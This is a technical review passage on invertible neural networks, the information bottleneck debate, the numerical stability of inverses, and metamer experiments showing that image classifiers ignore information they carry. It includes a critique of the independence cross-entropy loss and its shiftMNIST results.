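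Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, tested whether compression explains good performance on new data. They reproduced the original result with tanh units, but with rectifiers the estimate only rose. They explained the difference using a model with a single hidden unit. As a tanh unit's weight grows during training, its output is almost always close to −1 or 1, so nearly all inputs fall into two bins and the estimate drops to about one bit. A rectifier's output has no upper limit, so its positive values spread over more and more bins.

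Saxe and colleagues also found tanh networks that compressed and overfitted, and linear networks that did not compress but performed well on new data. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had attributed the compression to the randomness of ordinary training, which estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time. When Saxe and colleagues removed this randomness by using all the examples at every step, the tanh networks compressed just as much.

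One experiment by Saxe and colleagues partly supports the intuition behind the theory. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that were relevant to the task and 70 that were pure noise. The hidden layer's total information about the input did not fall, but its information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell. This happened while the network was learning the relevant inputs, not in a separate later phase. They calculated the information as if the hidden layer had a fixed amount of added noise, so this fall means that the irrelevant inputs had less effect on the layer, not that they had none.

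i-RevNet is therefore a counterexample to the theory if compression means losing information, because it works without losing any. But if compression means that images of the same class cluster together, i-RevNet may well compress, since Jacobsen and colleagues explain its success by contraction and separation. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already noted that invertible transformations don't change exact mutual information, and they proposed adding noise for this reason. A defender of the theory could therefore expect i-RevNet to show compression under a noisy measure. That would be a weaker claim than the one Jacobsen and colleagues set out to refute, because information that a little noise would hide is still in the code. The faint traces of colour in AlexNet's class scores seem to be a similar case.

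The dispute remained unsettled after 2019. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defends the finding that networks compress information, while accepting that the true mutual information is infinite. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) reports both fitting and compression phases in a network with rectifiers trained on handwritten digits, where Saxe and colleagues had found no compression outside the final layer. Nash and colleagues' estimate for a digit classifier also rose and then fell. *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression* (2023) used noisy layers, for which mutual information is well defined, and found no clear large-scale compression phase. The number of fitting and compression phases seemed to vary from layer to layer. These studies used different networks, noise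 and estimators, so their results do not directly contradict each other, but they give little support to a general law.

A separate problem arises even with a perfect measurement. In many classification tasks, the image fully determines the class. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) shows that in such tasks, every layer of a classifier that makes no errors must contain all the information about the class, so no layer trades any of that information for a smaller code.

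### Reversible classifiers since i-RevNet

Later designs mostly addressed the restrictions of coupling layers. Because these layers split their input into two halves, one cannot simply make an existing ResNet reversible. i-ResNet keeps the ordinary residual block and guarantees an inverse by limiting how strongly F can magnify differences. *m-RevNet* (Li and Gao, 2021) avoids the split by passing a second set of numbers from block to block. It still has ordinary downsampling layers, so like RevNet it saves memory but does not keep all the information.

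A bijective code also has to be as large as the image. Beitler, Sosnovik and Smeulders (2021) tried to combine coupling layers with compression in *PIE*. Their network repeatedly splits its code in two and keeps one part. They trained it to keep the discarded part close to values that can be predicted from the kept part, so that the inverse can fill in the predictions. This reduced images of handwritten digits from 784 numbers to 10. The inverse is only approximate and works only for images that resemble the training data, so it relies on a learned prior, as the trained decoders do.

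Reversible classifiers remain niche in 2025 and 2026. Most recent inversion studies use encoders such as CLIP, SigLIP2 and DINOv3, which are mainly vision transformers with ordinary residual blocks. Comparing the number of input and output values often does not rule out an exact inverse for these encoders, but their architecture does not provide a formula for one. Drexlin and colleagues therefore trained decoders for DINOv3 in 2026, and Shi and colleagues trained a sampler. Engineers have also built reversible transformers, but mainly to save memory, which was also the aim of Gomez and colleagues.

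Saving memory is a limited reason to accept the restrictions. Checkpointing, which stores the outputs of only some layers and recomputes the rest, also saves memory and works with any architecture. Gomez and colleagues calculate that it takes about as much extra computation as a RevNet. The memory required grows with the square root of the depth in simple checkpointing and does not grow with depth in a RevNet. For networks of moderate depth, this difference may not justify a redesign. Coupling layers are more firmly established in generative models and in tools for analysing ordinary classifiers, such as Rombach and colleagues' sampler.

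## Theory and measurement of how stable an inverse is

Even when an inverse exists, its reconstructions are reliable only if it does not magnify small changes in the features too much. Such changes come from rounding in computer arithmetic and from editing the features.

The earlier two-pixel code, which consists of the sum and one hundredth of the difference, is an example. It turns the image (2, 8) into (10, −0.06), which determines the image exactly. But if a computer rounds the code to one decimal place, it becomes (10, −0.1), and the exact inverse returns (0, 10).

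### Singular values and Lipschitz constants

For small changes to its input, a network behaves almost like a linear function. Its singular values are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks them in different directions. The two-pixel code stretches a change equal in both pixels by a factor of 1.41 and shrinks a change opposite in the two pixels to 0.014 of its size. The inverse undoes this shrinking, so it multiplies an error in the second number of the code by about 71. The condition number, the largest singular value divided by the smallest, is 100 here.

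If a singular value is zero, the code does not respond to small changes in that direction, and no inverse can recover them. If it is tiny but nonzero, an inverse may exist but will greatly magnify errors.

Singular values describe a network near one image and can vary between images. A function's Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, because it is the largest factor by which the function can magnify the distance between any two of them. If the network has a large Lipschitz constant, some small change to an image can alter the code a great deal, as in perturbation-based adversarial examples. If the inverse has a large Lipschitz constant, some large change to an image hardly alters the code.

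### When ordinary layers have an inverse

Most layers in an ordinary network compute weighted sums of their inputs and then apply a rectifier. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, treat the output of such a layer as a set of equations and inequalities. A positive output equals its weighted sum, which gives an equation, while a zero output gives only the inequality that the sum was not positive.

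For example, suppose a layer takes inputs a and b, computes a, b and −(a + b), and applies a rectifier to each. The input (2,8) gives the output (2,8,0), which determines both inputs. The input (−1,3) gives (0,3,0). This fixes b at 3, but a can be anything from −3 to 0. Without the third unit, a could be any negative number.

A layer with n inputs therefore needs n independent positive outputs to determine its input. In theory the inequalities can also narrow the possible inputs to a single point, but Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues consider this very unlikely unless someone designs the layer for it.

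They tested a network that takes 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and has 3,500 units in its first layer. Digits that produced at least 784 positive outputs should be uniquely recoverable. With 723 to 784 positive outputs, the pre-image set was bounded for some digits and unbounded for others, and with fewer than 723 it was always unbounded. So a layer with more than four times as many units as the image has pixels can still lose information about some images. In another network, with 100 units in the first layer, they turned a 3 into shapes resembling a 6 and a 4 without changing any of the 100 outputs.

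In *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations*, Bruna, Szlam and LeCun (2013) look for conditions that guarantee an inverse for every possible input. If the layer adds no constants to its weighted sums, the units that are positive for an n-dimensional input x are zero for −x. Recovering each of these two inputs requires n positive outputs from different units, so the layer needs at least 2n units.

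Pooling raises the number of outputs needed to determine the input. Bruna and colleagues studied layers that apply random filters and keep the largest absolute value in each pool. With N inputs, 4N pools are enough to determine the input with probability 1, except for its overall sign. If each pool instead outputs the square root of the sum of squares, 2N − 1 pools are enough. Pool size does not affect these guarantees, but it does affect how stable the inverse is. AlexNet's first pooling layer falls far short of both conditions, with 69,984 outputs for 154,587 inputs.

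These guarantees assume nothing about which inputs are likely, and a prior based on typical inputs can greatly reduce the number of measurements needed. Bruna and colleagues compressed handwritten digits to 100 numbers each and tried to recover them from pooled values. The guarantee that square-root pooling preserves the information needs 199 pools, but an algorithm that started from similar training digits recovered the compressed digits exactly from 130. A standard algorithm without training data did much worse, with an average squared cosine of 0.48 between the result and the original, where 1 is perfect.

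### Sparse recovery with random weights

Trained decoders reconstruct images well even from layers that don't meet these conditions. In *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017) try to explain this with ideas from compressive sensing, the theory of recovering signals made of only a few components.

They assume that the layer's input x is a sum of a few of the layer's filter patterns, x = Wᵀz. The matrix W applies the filters, and z lists how strongly each pattern is present at each position, with at most one nonzero entry in each pooling block. They also assume that the filters are random and come in positive and negative pairs, so that whenever a rectifier removes a value, the paired filter keeps it.

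Under these assumptions, the patterns are nearly perpendicular to each other, and Wᵀ almost preserves lengths:

(1 − δ) ‖z‖² ≤ ‖Wᵀz‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖z‖²

Applying the filters to x then gives approximately z, and max pooling removes most of the small errors. Multiplying the result by Wᵀ gives an approximation of x. If the same δ holds for sums of two such sparse lists, the relative error is at most

5δ / (1 − δ) · √((1 + δ) / (1 − δ))

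For δ = 0.05 this is 28%. For δ = 0.15 it is 103%, which is worse than the 100% error of returning only zeros, so the bound is useful only when lengths change very little.

Gilbert and colleagues checked the theory on VGGNet, a trained classifier. In most layers, its filters are several times more alike than random ones, contrary to the theory's assumptions. But in the layer they examined most closely, lengths changed by only about 5%.

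The reconstructions are less convincing. When they rebuilt the features of four pooling layers using the learned filters, the errors were between 90% and 105% of the features' length. All zeros would give 100%, and unrelated features of the same length would give 141%. They then used a trained decoder to turn the rebuilt features into images. At the fourth pooling layer, the image error was 38%, compared with 44% for random features. The decoder also received the positions of the maxima in each pooling block, which evidently supplied much of the picture. The theory plausibly explains why a single random layer loses little, but it does not yet explain reconstruction from a deep trained network.

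### How i-RevNet can be both unstable and accurate

i-RevNet needs none of these conditions because its architecture guarantees an inverse. To find out how stable this inverse is, Jacobsen and colleagues computed the bijective network's singular values for an ImageNet photograph, which they describe as typical. The largest 1,000 accounted for 80% of the sum of squared singular values, and the largest 10,000 for 97%. The network has 150,528 inputs, so a small part of the possible changes to an image produces nearly all the movement in the code.

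The full calculation would involve a matrix with about 23 billion entries. According to Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues, the published values come from windows of the input, so they are only an estimate for the whole network. If the same proportions held for all 150,528 directions, the typical stretching factor in the strongest 1,000 would be about 60 times that in the weakest 140,000. The factors for the weakest individual directions could be far smaller than is typical of that weakest group.

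Jacobsen and colleagues call the inversion ill-conditioned, yet they found an average relative reconstruction error of 3 in a million on ImageNet's validation images and 5 in a million on 10,000 images of random noise.

The two results are compatible because rounding errors are small. In single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, rounding changes the result of one operation by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. An error of 3 in a million is about 50 times that. Even if the inverse magnified rounding errors a thousandfold, they would be invisible. Rounding errors also spread over many directions instead of concentrating in the weakest one. i-RevNet's inverse also subtracts the same function that the forward calculation added, so inaccuracies in computing that function largely cancel.

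Editing the features can change the image much more than rounding does, because an edit is usually far larger than a rounding error. In the two-pixel example, adding 0.05 to the second number changes the code by 0.5% of its length but turns the image (2,8) into (4.5,5.5), a change of 43%. Adding 0.05 to the first number instead gives (2.025,8.025), a change of 0.4%. The effect of an edit therefore depends mainly on its direction. This may be why the images that Jacobsen and colleagues decoded from points between two codes were noisy, since a mixture of two codes can easily be slightly wrong in the weak directions, and the inverse magnifies the error.

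Weak directions also slow down gradient descent on the image. The error along each direction shrinks at a rate proportional to the square of its singular value, so in the two-pixel example gradient descent corrects the difference 10,000 times more slowly than the sum. For a network like i-RevNet, gradient descent might match the code closely while leaving much of the image wrong, even though the exact formula recovers the whole image.

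Ordinary networks have a similar spread of singular values. In a small classifier without pooling, Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues found that the largest singular values grew from layer to layer while the smallest ones shrank. A layer that reduced the resolution removed the smallest ones, which made the remaining directions easier to invert but made the network invariant to more changes. Replacing the rectifier with an invertible function does not avoid this trade-off. A "leaky" rectifier that multiplies negative values by 0.01 loses no information, but its inverse multiplies any error in those values by 100.

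### Exploding inverses

Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Mitigating Exploding Inverses in Invertible Neural Networks*, show that some invertible networks do fail from rounding alone. Their explanation starts with a simple bound. Let z = F(x) be the exact code and z + δ the code that the computer actually produces. By the definition of the Lipschitz constant, Lip, even a perfect inverse calculation can then miss x by as much as Lip(F⁻¹) · ‖δ‖. The inverse calculation adds a rounding error of its own, δ₂. For the reconstruction x̂, this gives

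‖x − x̂‖ ≤ Lip(F⁻¹) · ‖δ‖ + ‖δ₂‖

How large Lip(F⁻¹) can become depends on the type of coupling layer. The additive layers in i-RevNet compute y₂ = x₂ + t(x₁). Both the layer and its inverse have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + Lip(t), whatever the input. Affine coupling layers, which are common in image generators, also multiply by a factor that depends on the other half:

y₂ = x₂ · g(x₁) + t(x₁)
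x₂ = (y₂ − t(x₁)) / g(x₁)

The inverse divides by the factor g(x₁), which is never zero but can be very close to it. No single bound on the sensitivity of y₂ holds for all inputs, because a change in x₁ alters g(x₁), and the effect on y₂ grows with the size of x₂.

In an example by Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues, x₂ starts at 1, and each layer multiplies it by 0.1 and adds 0.123456789. After eight layers, the result is about 0.137, and the original x₂ contributes only 0.00000001 of it. Neighbouring single-precision numbers near 0.137 are about 0.000000015 apart, so the computer can't reliably distinguish an original value of 1 from 0 or 2. Inverting each layer multiplies the rounding error by ten, until the error is about as large as the original x₂. If the layers only added 0.123456789, the result would be about 1.99, and subtracting would recover x₂ to within roughly a millionth.

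The bounds describe the worst case and become very loose in deep networks. If each of i-RevNet's 100 blocks could double an error, the bound for the whole network would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. The measured error shows that errors grow far less than this on the images tested. The bounds are more useful for comparing designs than for predicting errors.

To see how often real models fail, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues tested two image generators trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. Glow uses affine coupling, while Residual Flow uses residual blocks with a limited Lipschitz constant. They encoded 10,000 images from each of several other collections and ran the models backwards. The table shows how often Glow returned infinite values and the average error on the remaining images. Residual Flow never returned infinite values.

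| Test images | Glow, share of failures | Glow, error on the rest | Residual Flow, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.029 |
| House numbers | 0% | 0.00006 | 0.073 |
| Places | 24.9% | 0.099 | 0.029 |
| Textures | 37.0% | 0.078 | 0.020 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 38.9% | 0.16 | 0.035 |
| Uniform noise | 100% | none left | 0.017 |

On images like their training data, Glow is several hundred times more accurate than Residual Flow, probably because Residual Flow only approximates its inverse. Testing a model on such images would therefore not reveal its failures on other images.

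Glow's training partly explains the difference. Its loss penalises very small singular values, which keeps the inverse stable, but only around the training images. Even there, Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues found inputs that a model trained on photographs of faces reconstructed with severe errors. These inputs were within less than one brightness level of a training image, so an adversary could break an inverse with a change too small to see.

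### i-ResNet and other remedies

i-ResNet, on which Residual Flow builds, prevents exploding inverses through its design. Each block computes y = x + g(x), as in an ordinary ResNet, but training keeps the Lipschitz constant of g at or below some number c that is less than 1. The outputs for two inputs x and x′ then differ by at least ‖x − x′‖ − c‖x − x′‖, so distinct inputs cannot share an output. The inverse of a block magnifies errors by at most 1/(1 − c), which is 5 for c = 0.8.

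No formula gives x directly, but one can find it by repeating a simple step:

new guess = y − g(old guess)

Because g changes by at most c times any change in its input, each step reduces the error to at most c times its previous size. For example, if g(x) = x/2 and y = 6, the guesses starting from 6 are 3, 4.5, 3.75 and 4.125, which approach the correct answer, 4. With c = 0.8, reducing the error a millionfold can take 62 steps for each block.

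This makes i-ResNet unsuitable for saving memory during training, since the software would have to repeat the search constantly. The limit on g also restricts how much one block can change distances. With c = 0.8, a block can't stretch any distance by more than a factor of 1.8 or shrink it to less than a fifth of its original length.

Behrmann, Vicol and colleagues also tested milder remedies, such as restricting the scaling factor in affine coupling to between 0.5 and 1, so that the inverse never multiplies by more than 2 at this step. On CIFAR-10, this removed the visible errors in generated images without making the model worse at predicting new images. But in a test with two-dimensional data, the inverse still failed far from the training data.

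Another remedy adds a penalty to the training loss for large differences between F(x) and F(x + εv), where v is a random direction and ε is small. It penalises the inverse in the same way. A third remedy adds Glow's generative loss with a small weight. Both the penalty and the generative loss were tested on CIFAR-10 classifiers, which are not normally trained to have stable inverses.

| Coupling | Addition to the loss | Accuracy | Reconstruction error | Smallest singular value | Largest singular value |
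|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | none | 89.7% | 0.043 | 0.061 | 4,400 |
| Additive | difference penalty | 89.7% | 0.0011 | 0.087 | 26 |
| Additive | generative loss | 89.5% | 0.0010 | 0.039 | 66 |
| Affine | none | 89.1% | infinite | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 1,700 |
| Affine | difference penalty | 89.5% | 0.0010 | 0.096 | 15 |
| Affine | generative loss | 89.7% | 0.0013 | 0.035 | 77 |

Without extra terms in its loss, the affine classifier shrank changes in one direction by a factor of about 500 billion, so in practice it lost that information despite being invertible in theory. Both extra terms prevented this without meaningfully reducing accuracy.

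These results extend the argument from i-RevNet, whose uneven singular values left open the possibility that a good classifier must at least come close to discarding most of the image. The stabilised classifiers come much less close to doing so and are equally accurate, though only on tiny photographs and in comparison with networks of the same design.

### Injectivity results for transformers

Several recent papers prove that transformers are injective, mostly for text. According to *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), language models of the usual design almost surely give different prompts different hidden states. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) explains that, for a finite set of prompts, the weights that give two of them the same hidden state are a negligible part of all possible weights, and that training for a limited time does not lead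 to such weights. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a related result for transformers with random initial weights.

*QuoVLA* (2026), a paper on models that control robots using images and instructions, extends the text result to inputs that include images. It assumes that the step from image to tokens is injective on the images considered, so the result cannot show whether a vision encoder loses information.

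Inversion can also fail at the first layer of a vision transformer, which turns each image patch into a token. *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (2024) points out that this layer can have a nullspace, a set of changes to the patch that leave the token exactly the same, so no later layer can respond to them. A nullspace must exist whenever the token has fewer numbers than the patch. For example, if a patch of 768 values becomes a token of 384 numbers, changing the patch in at least 384 independent directions has no effect on the token.

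Such a layer can still be injective on digital images, because their pixel values are whole numbers and moving within the nullspace usually requires fractional changes. Suppose the code of a two-pixel image is the left pixel plus √2 times the right one. No two images with whole-number pixels share a code, since √2 is irrational. But the very different images (239,0) and (0,169) have the codes 239 and 239.002, which become identical when rounded to one decimal place.

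Proving that the inverse is continuous does not solve this problem either. An appendix to *Randomized-MLP Regularization Improves Domain Adaptation and Interpretability in DINOv2* (2025) includes the standard result that a continuous, injective function on a closed and bounded set of inputs has a continuous inverse. The function x³ between −1 and 1 meets these conditions, but it turns 0.01 into 0.000001, so its inverse can magnify an error near zero 10,000 times. Closer to zero, the factor grows without limit. Knowing whether a reconstruction from a vision transformer is trustworthy requires either a lower limit on how far apart the codes of different images are or a measurement of the singular values.

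## Experiments that change an image's content while the classifier's output stays fixed

A reconstruction cannot show whether a classifier uses the information in its features. One test is to hold the classifier's output fixed and see how much of the image can change. i-RevNet is not quite suited to this test because its last few operations have no inverse. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) removed the remaining information loss by using a fully invertible RevNet.

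The network has as many outputs as inputs. In a task with C classes, C of the outputs are logits, and the largest logit determines the predicted class. The other outputs, called nuisance variables, don't affect the prediction. The logits and nuisance variables together determine the image exactly, so one can keep the logits, replace the nuisance variables and run the network backwards to produce a new image.

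### How the network works

The design combines i-RevNet with components of the image generator Glow. In the ImageNet version, the first three of the four stages use additive coupling layers and the last uses affine ones. A discrete cosine transform replaces the averaging at the end of i-RevNet. It rewrites each grid of feature values as a sum of wave patterns, from a constant one to rapidly alternating ones. For a grid of two values, a and b, the transform gives (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The first is proportional to the average, and the second preserves the difference, which averaging would discard. The network takes its logits from the slowly varying patterns, so the transform works much like i-RevNet's averaging but loses no information.

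The network's top-1 error on ImageNet is 29.5%, close to that of VGG19 (28.7%) and ResNet-18 (30.4%) but higher than that of i-RevNet (26.7%) and ResNet-50 (24.7%).

### Swapping the nuisance variables

Suppose the code of a two-pixel image is the sum of the pixels followed by the second pixel. The sum represents the logits, and the second pixel is the nuisance variable. As in the earlier example, the true class is the side with the brighter pixel, and a poor classifier answers "right" for sums up to 10 and "left" for higher sums. The image (2,8) has the code (10,8), and the image (9,2) has the code (11,2). The classifier classifies both images correctly.

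Now combine the sum from (2,8) with the second pixel from (9,2). The code (10,2) decodes to (8,2), while the original code (10,8) still decodes to (2,8). The new image has its brighter pixel on the left, but its sum is 10, so the classifier still answers "right". Jacobsen and colleagues call this procedure metameric sampling. For an invertible network F, with logits z_s from one image and nuisance variables z̃_n from another, the metamer is

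x_met = F⁻¹(z_s, z̃_n)

Metameric sampling preserves all of an image's logits, so the metamer has the same probability for every class as well as the same predicted class. Images that share all of a given image's features at some layer are a subset of those that share its logits, which are a subset of those that receive the same class. (The paper prints the second relation backwards.) A metamer is an invariance-based adversarial example if its true class differs from the original image's. The true class is the one an "oracle", in practice a person, would assign.

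The image (8,2) is also a perturbation-based adversarial example. One of its pixels is slightly darker than in (9,2) and its true class is the same, but the classifier's answer changes from "left" to "right". Jacobsen and colleagues note that without a limit on the size of the change, the same image can be an example of either kind, depending on the image it is compared with.

### Spheres, digits and photographs

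They used an artificial task to test the method without human judges. A network must decide whether a point with 100 coordinates lies on a sphere of radius 1 or one of radius 10. The point's distance from the centre determines its true class, even if the point has been manipulated. After training on 500,000 points, the fully invertible network classified 100,000 new ones without error.

They then plotted the first classifier's output on a plane through a data point and one of its metamers. On such planes, points could move from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the output. A second classifier, trained only on the nuisance variables, also classified all the new points correctly but did not make this mistake, so the training data had been sufficient to learn the distinction that the first classifier missed.

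A classifier can be perfect on random points and still fail in this way because length in 100 dimensions is spread over many coordinates, each typically contributing about 1% of the squared length. If the classifier ignores one coordinate of a point on the outer sphere, the remaining coordinates have a length of about 9.95 instead of 10, still far above the halfway mark of 5.5. But an adversary can move an inner point to the outer sphere by raising the ignored coordinate to about 9.95, and the classifier's output stays the same. Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that ignores one coordinate and confirmed that it could reach perfect accuracy on ordinary test points. Its accuracy fell to chance when they moved all the inner points outwards by changing that coordinate.

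They next trained fully invertible networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and on ImageNet. On both, the metamers looked like the images that supplied the nuisance variables, apart from occasional coloured artefacts on ImageNet. An ImageNet metamer could show an entirely different object from the image that supplied its logits, yet have the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes.

Such images must exist, since a vast number of images share any given set of 1,000 scores. The experiment shows that some of them look nearly natural and clearly belong to other classes, and that a single backward pass finds them. It also separates the information present in the code from the information the network uses, and does so unusually clearly. On MNIST, a new classifier trained on the nuisance variables had a test error of 0.34%, slightly below the 0.39% of the network's own logits. The part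 of the code that the network's decision never used therefore contained nearly everything needed to identify the digit.

These experiments are compatible with the earlier finding that decoders can rebuild much of a photograph from the class scores. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) also reconstructs images from the logits of a ResNet-152. A decoder produces a likely photograph, and 1,000 logits greatly narrow down which photographs are possible. The same logits leave almost any content possible when any image is allowed. In the terms used so far, the content is recoverable from the logits with a prior but not present in them.

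### Ordinary networks

To check that the failure was not limited to invertible networks, Jacobsen and colleagues attacked an ordinary ResNet-152. Because this network has no inverse, they used 3,000 steps of gradient descent to change one image, minimising the mean squared difference between its logits and those of another image. The method is essentially Sabour and colleagues' feature adversary, with logits as the features and no limit on how much a pixel may change. It produced images with very different content and nearly the same logits.

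The result extends the finding to a standard classifier, but it does not separate excessive invariance from excessive sensitivity. As with other feature adversaries, the logits may match because of faint noise to which the network is too sensitive. The same could be true of the invertible network's metamers, just as (8,2) differs only slightly from (9,2). Jacobsen and colleagues compare the metamers with their sources by eye, which would not reveal a faint perturbation.

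*Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) traces paths between images in common vision models. Its method, Level Set Traversal, starts from one image and moves towards another, taking only small steps perpendicular to the gradient of the model's confidence. Each step hardly changes the confidence. In the two-pixel example, the gradient of the sum points along (1,1), so the method would move along (1,−1), from (2,8) through (5,5) to (8,2), keeping the sum at 10.

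On natural-image datasets, the method found paths from a starting image to images that people would consider extremely different, while the model's confidence in the original class stayed nearly constant. Confidence also stayed nearly constant along the straight line between the two end images. Isolated points of fine noise would not produce this result, so it is better evidence of broad insensitivity than a single matched pair of images.

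### Codes that no photograph has

One can object that swapping codes creates images unlike anything the network was trained on, and that errors on such images reveal little about its normal behaviour. Jacobsen and colleagues state the condition under which metamers would follow the same distribution as real images, which is that the logits and nuisance variables are independent:

P(z_s, z_n) = P(z_s) · P(z_n)

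Their own measurements show that this condition fails for an ordinarily trained network. On MNIST, a classifier using the logits and one using the nuisance variables are both wrong on fewer than 0.4% of test digits, so the two disagree on at most 0.73% of them. Swapping between a 3 and an 8 deliberately creates this rare disagreement. Some swapped codes may not correspond to any possible image. For example, if the second pixel comes from the image (5,30), the code (10,30) decodes to (−20,30), which is impossible because a pixel can't have negative brightness.

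The inverse may also be less reliable for unusual codes. Behrmann and colleagues found that Glow's inverse often failed on images unlike its training data, and Glow has affine coupling layers like those in the last stage of the ImageNet network. This problem is easy to check for by running a metamer forwards through the network to see whether it has the intended logits.

The objection limits the conclusion to unusual images, and metamers alone are not evidence that the network makes mistakes on photographs. But an adversary can choose unusual images, so the objection does not show that the classifier is safe from attack. The architecture also ensures that the decision does not depend on the nuisance variables once the logits are fixed, and the objection does not change this.

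A related failure occurs without such constructed images. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) presents six cases in which three visual question-answering models, including Qwen3-VL, answered that visible objects were absent or gave the wrong colours, with confidence above 0.99. Removing the relevant part of the image hardly affected their answers, although the paper reports that the visual evidence was detectable in the image encoder. These are selected cases from a different kind of model, so they do not replicate the metamer experiments, but they are another example of information that is present and unused.

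### Why training permits this

Jacobsen and colleagues attribute the unused information to the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. Minimising it increases a lower bound on I(y;z_s), the information that the logits z_s contain about the label y. With ten equally common digits, the label contains log 10, or about 2.3 nats, of information. Once the logits contain all 2.3 nats, using further cues to the label does not reduce the loss.

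An invertible network neither loses nor adds information, so the image's information about the label is what the nuisance variables z_n contain plus what the logits add to it:

I(y;x) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s|z_n)

After ordinary training, the logits and the nuisance variables can each contain nearly 2.3 nats of information about the label, as they do on MNIST, so the logits add almost nothing to what the nuisance variables already contain. If training removed all label information from the nuisance variables, the logits would have to contain the full 2.3 nats.

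The independence cross-entropy loss is meant to achieve this. It adds a second classifier, D, which tries to predict the label from the nuisance variables:

L = −log p(y|z_s) + log D(y|z_n)

D is trained to maximize the second term by giving the correct class a high probability. The main network is trained to minimize both terms, so it has to classify well from the logits while making D fail. Jacobsen and colleagues also add a likelihood term that pushes the nuisance variables towards a simple distribution of independent values, which helps separate them from the logits.

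The loss depends on D being a good classifier, because D's performance gives only a lower bound on the label information in the nuisance variables. A network could satisfy the loss by storing the label in a form that D cannot decode. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore repeated the swapping test after training. In the examples they show, replacing the nuisance variables now changed the style of a digit but not which digit it was. The error on ordinary test digits was practically unchanged, at 0.38%.

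A classifier trained afterwards on the new nuisance variables had an error of 27.7%, up from 0.34%. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they had removed most of the label information. But guessing would give an error of about 90%, so much of it remained. Fano's inequality, which relates a classifier's error rate to the information available to it, implies that the nuisance variables still contained at least 1.1 of the 2.3 nats of label information, so the loss had removed at most slightly more than half. Some of the remainder may be harmless, because style can help to predict a digit without defining it. For example, a 1 usually takes less ink than an 8.

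### The theorem and its premises

A theorem in the same paper is meant to show that the loss protects a classifier when the data change. It compares the training data with shifted data, such as images from which a cue has disappeared, and has three premises:

I_train(y;z_n) = 0
I_shift(y;z_n) ≤ I_train(y;z_n)
I_shift(y;z_s|z_n) ≤ I_shift(y;z_s)

The top line requires that training has removed all label information from the nuisance variables. The 27.7% error shows that some remained on MNIST, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the trained network.

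The middle line requires that the shift not make the nuisance variables more informative about the label. Together with the top line, this means they remain completely uninformative. This is a strong assumption about an adversary. If someone found swaps that changed the true class along with the nuisance variables, the shifted data would violate the assumption and the theorem would not apply.

The bottom line excludes cases in which the two parts of the code are informative only in combination. Suppose the logits z_s and the nuisance variables z_n are each 0 or 1 at random, and the label is 1 if they differ and 0 otherwise. Neither alone reveals anything about the label, but together they determine it. A lack of label information in the nuisance variables would therefore not guarantee that the logits contain any.

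The proof in the appendix is short. Because the shifted nuisance variables are uninformative, all the label information in a shifted image equals I_shift(y;z_s|z_n), which by the bottom line is at most I_shift(y;z_s). The logits are computed from the image, so they cannot contain more label information than it does. The two quantities must therefore be equal:

I_shift(y;z_s) = I_shift(y;x)

The three premises do not imply the theorem's stronger printed conclusion, that I_shift(y;z_s) equals I_train(y;x), the label information in the original training images. If the top line holds, a shift that turns every image into the same blank picture satisfies the premises, because all the shifted quantities are zero. The logits then contain no label information, whereas the printed conclusion would require 2.3 nats. That conclusion needs a further premise, that the shifted images contain as much information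 about their labels as the training images did. This is reasonable if a digit loses an extra cue but keeps its shape.

Even with that premise, the theorem does not guarantee correct answers. It concerns the information in the logits, while accuracy also depends on whether the largest logit still belongs to the right class. If a shift gave every 3 the logits of an 8 and every 8 the logits of a 3, the classifier would get all of them wrong. The logits would still contain all the label information, because swapping the two outputs would correct the errors.

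### shiftMNIST

To test the loss under such shifts, Jacobsen and colleagues created shiftMNIST, in which each training digit has an extra cue to its class. In one version, the position of a single bright pixel on the left border encodes the class. In the other, each class has its own type of background texture. The test images lack the pixel in the first version and have randomly assigned textures in the second, so a classifier has to recognise the digit's shape.

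All the networks made almost no errors while the additional cue was available. The table shows their error rates after the shift; guessing would give an error rate of about 90%.

| Network and training loss | Pixel removed | Textures randomised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Fully invertible RevNet, independence loss | 34.7% | 60.0% |

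The paper reports improvements of almost 38 percentage points for the pixel and around 28 for the textures, but these figures compare the invertible network using the new loss with a ResNet using the old one. (In the paper's table, the larger difference is 39.1 points.) With the architecture held constant, the new loss reduced the error by 22.4 points for the pixel and 13.7 for the textures. Replacing the ResNet with the invertible network under the old loss reduced the error by 16.7 and 14.1 points, so for the textures the architecture mattered about as much as the loss.

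The improvement supports the explanation that cross-entropy lets a network stop learning once it has found the easiest cue. However, the classifier still gets 60% of clearly drawn digits wrong, so the problem is not solved. The shape and the extra cue always agreed during training, so the network had no way to learn which to use when they conflict. The tests also used only digits and did not include perturbation-based attacks.

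### When robustness to small changes does harm

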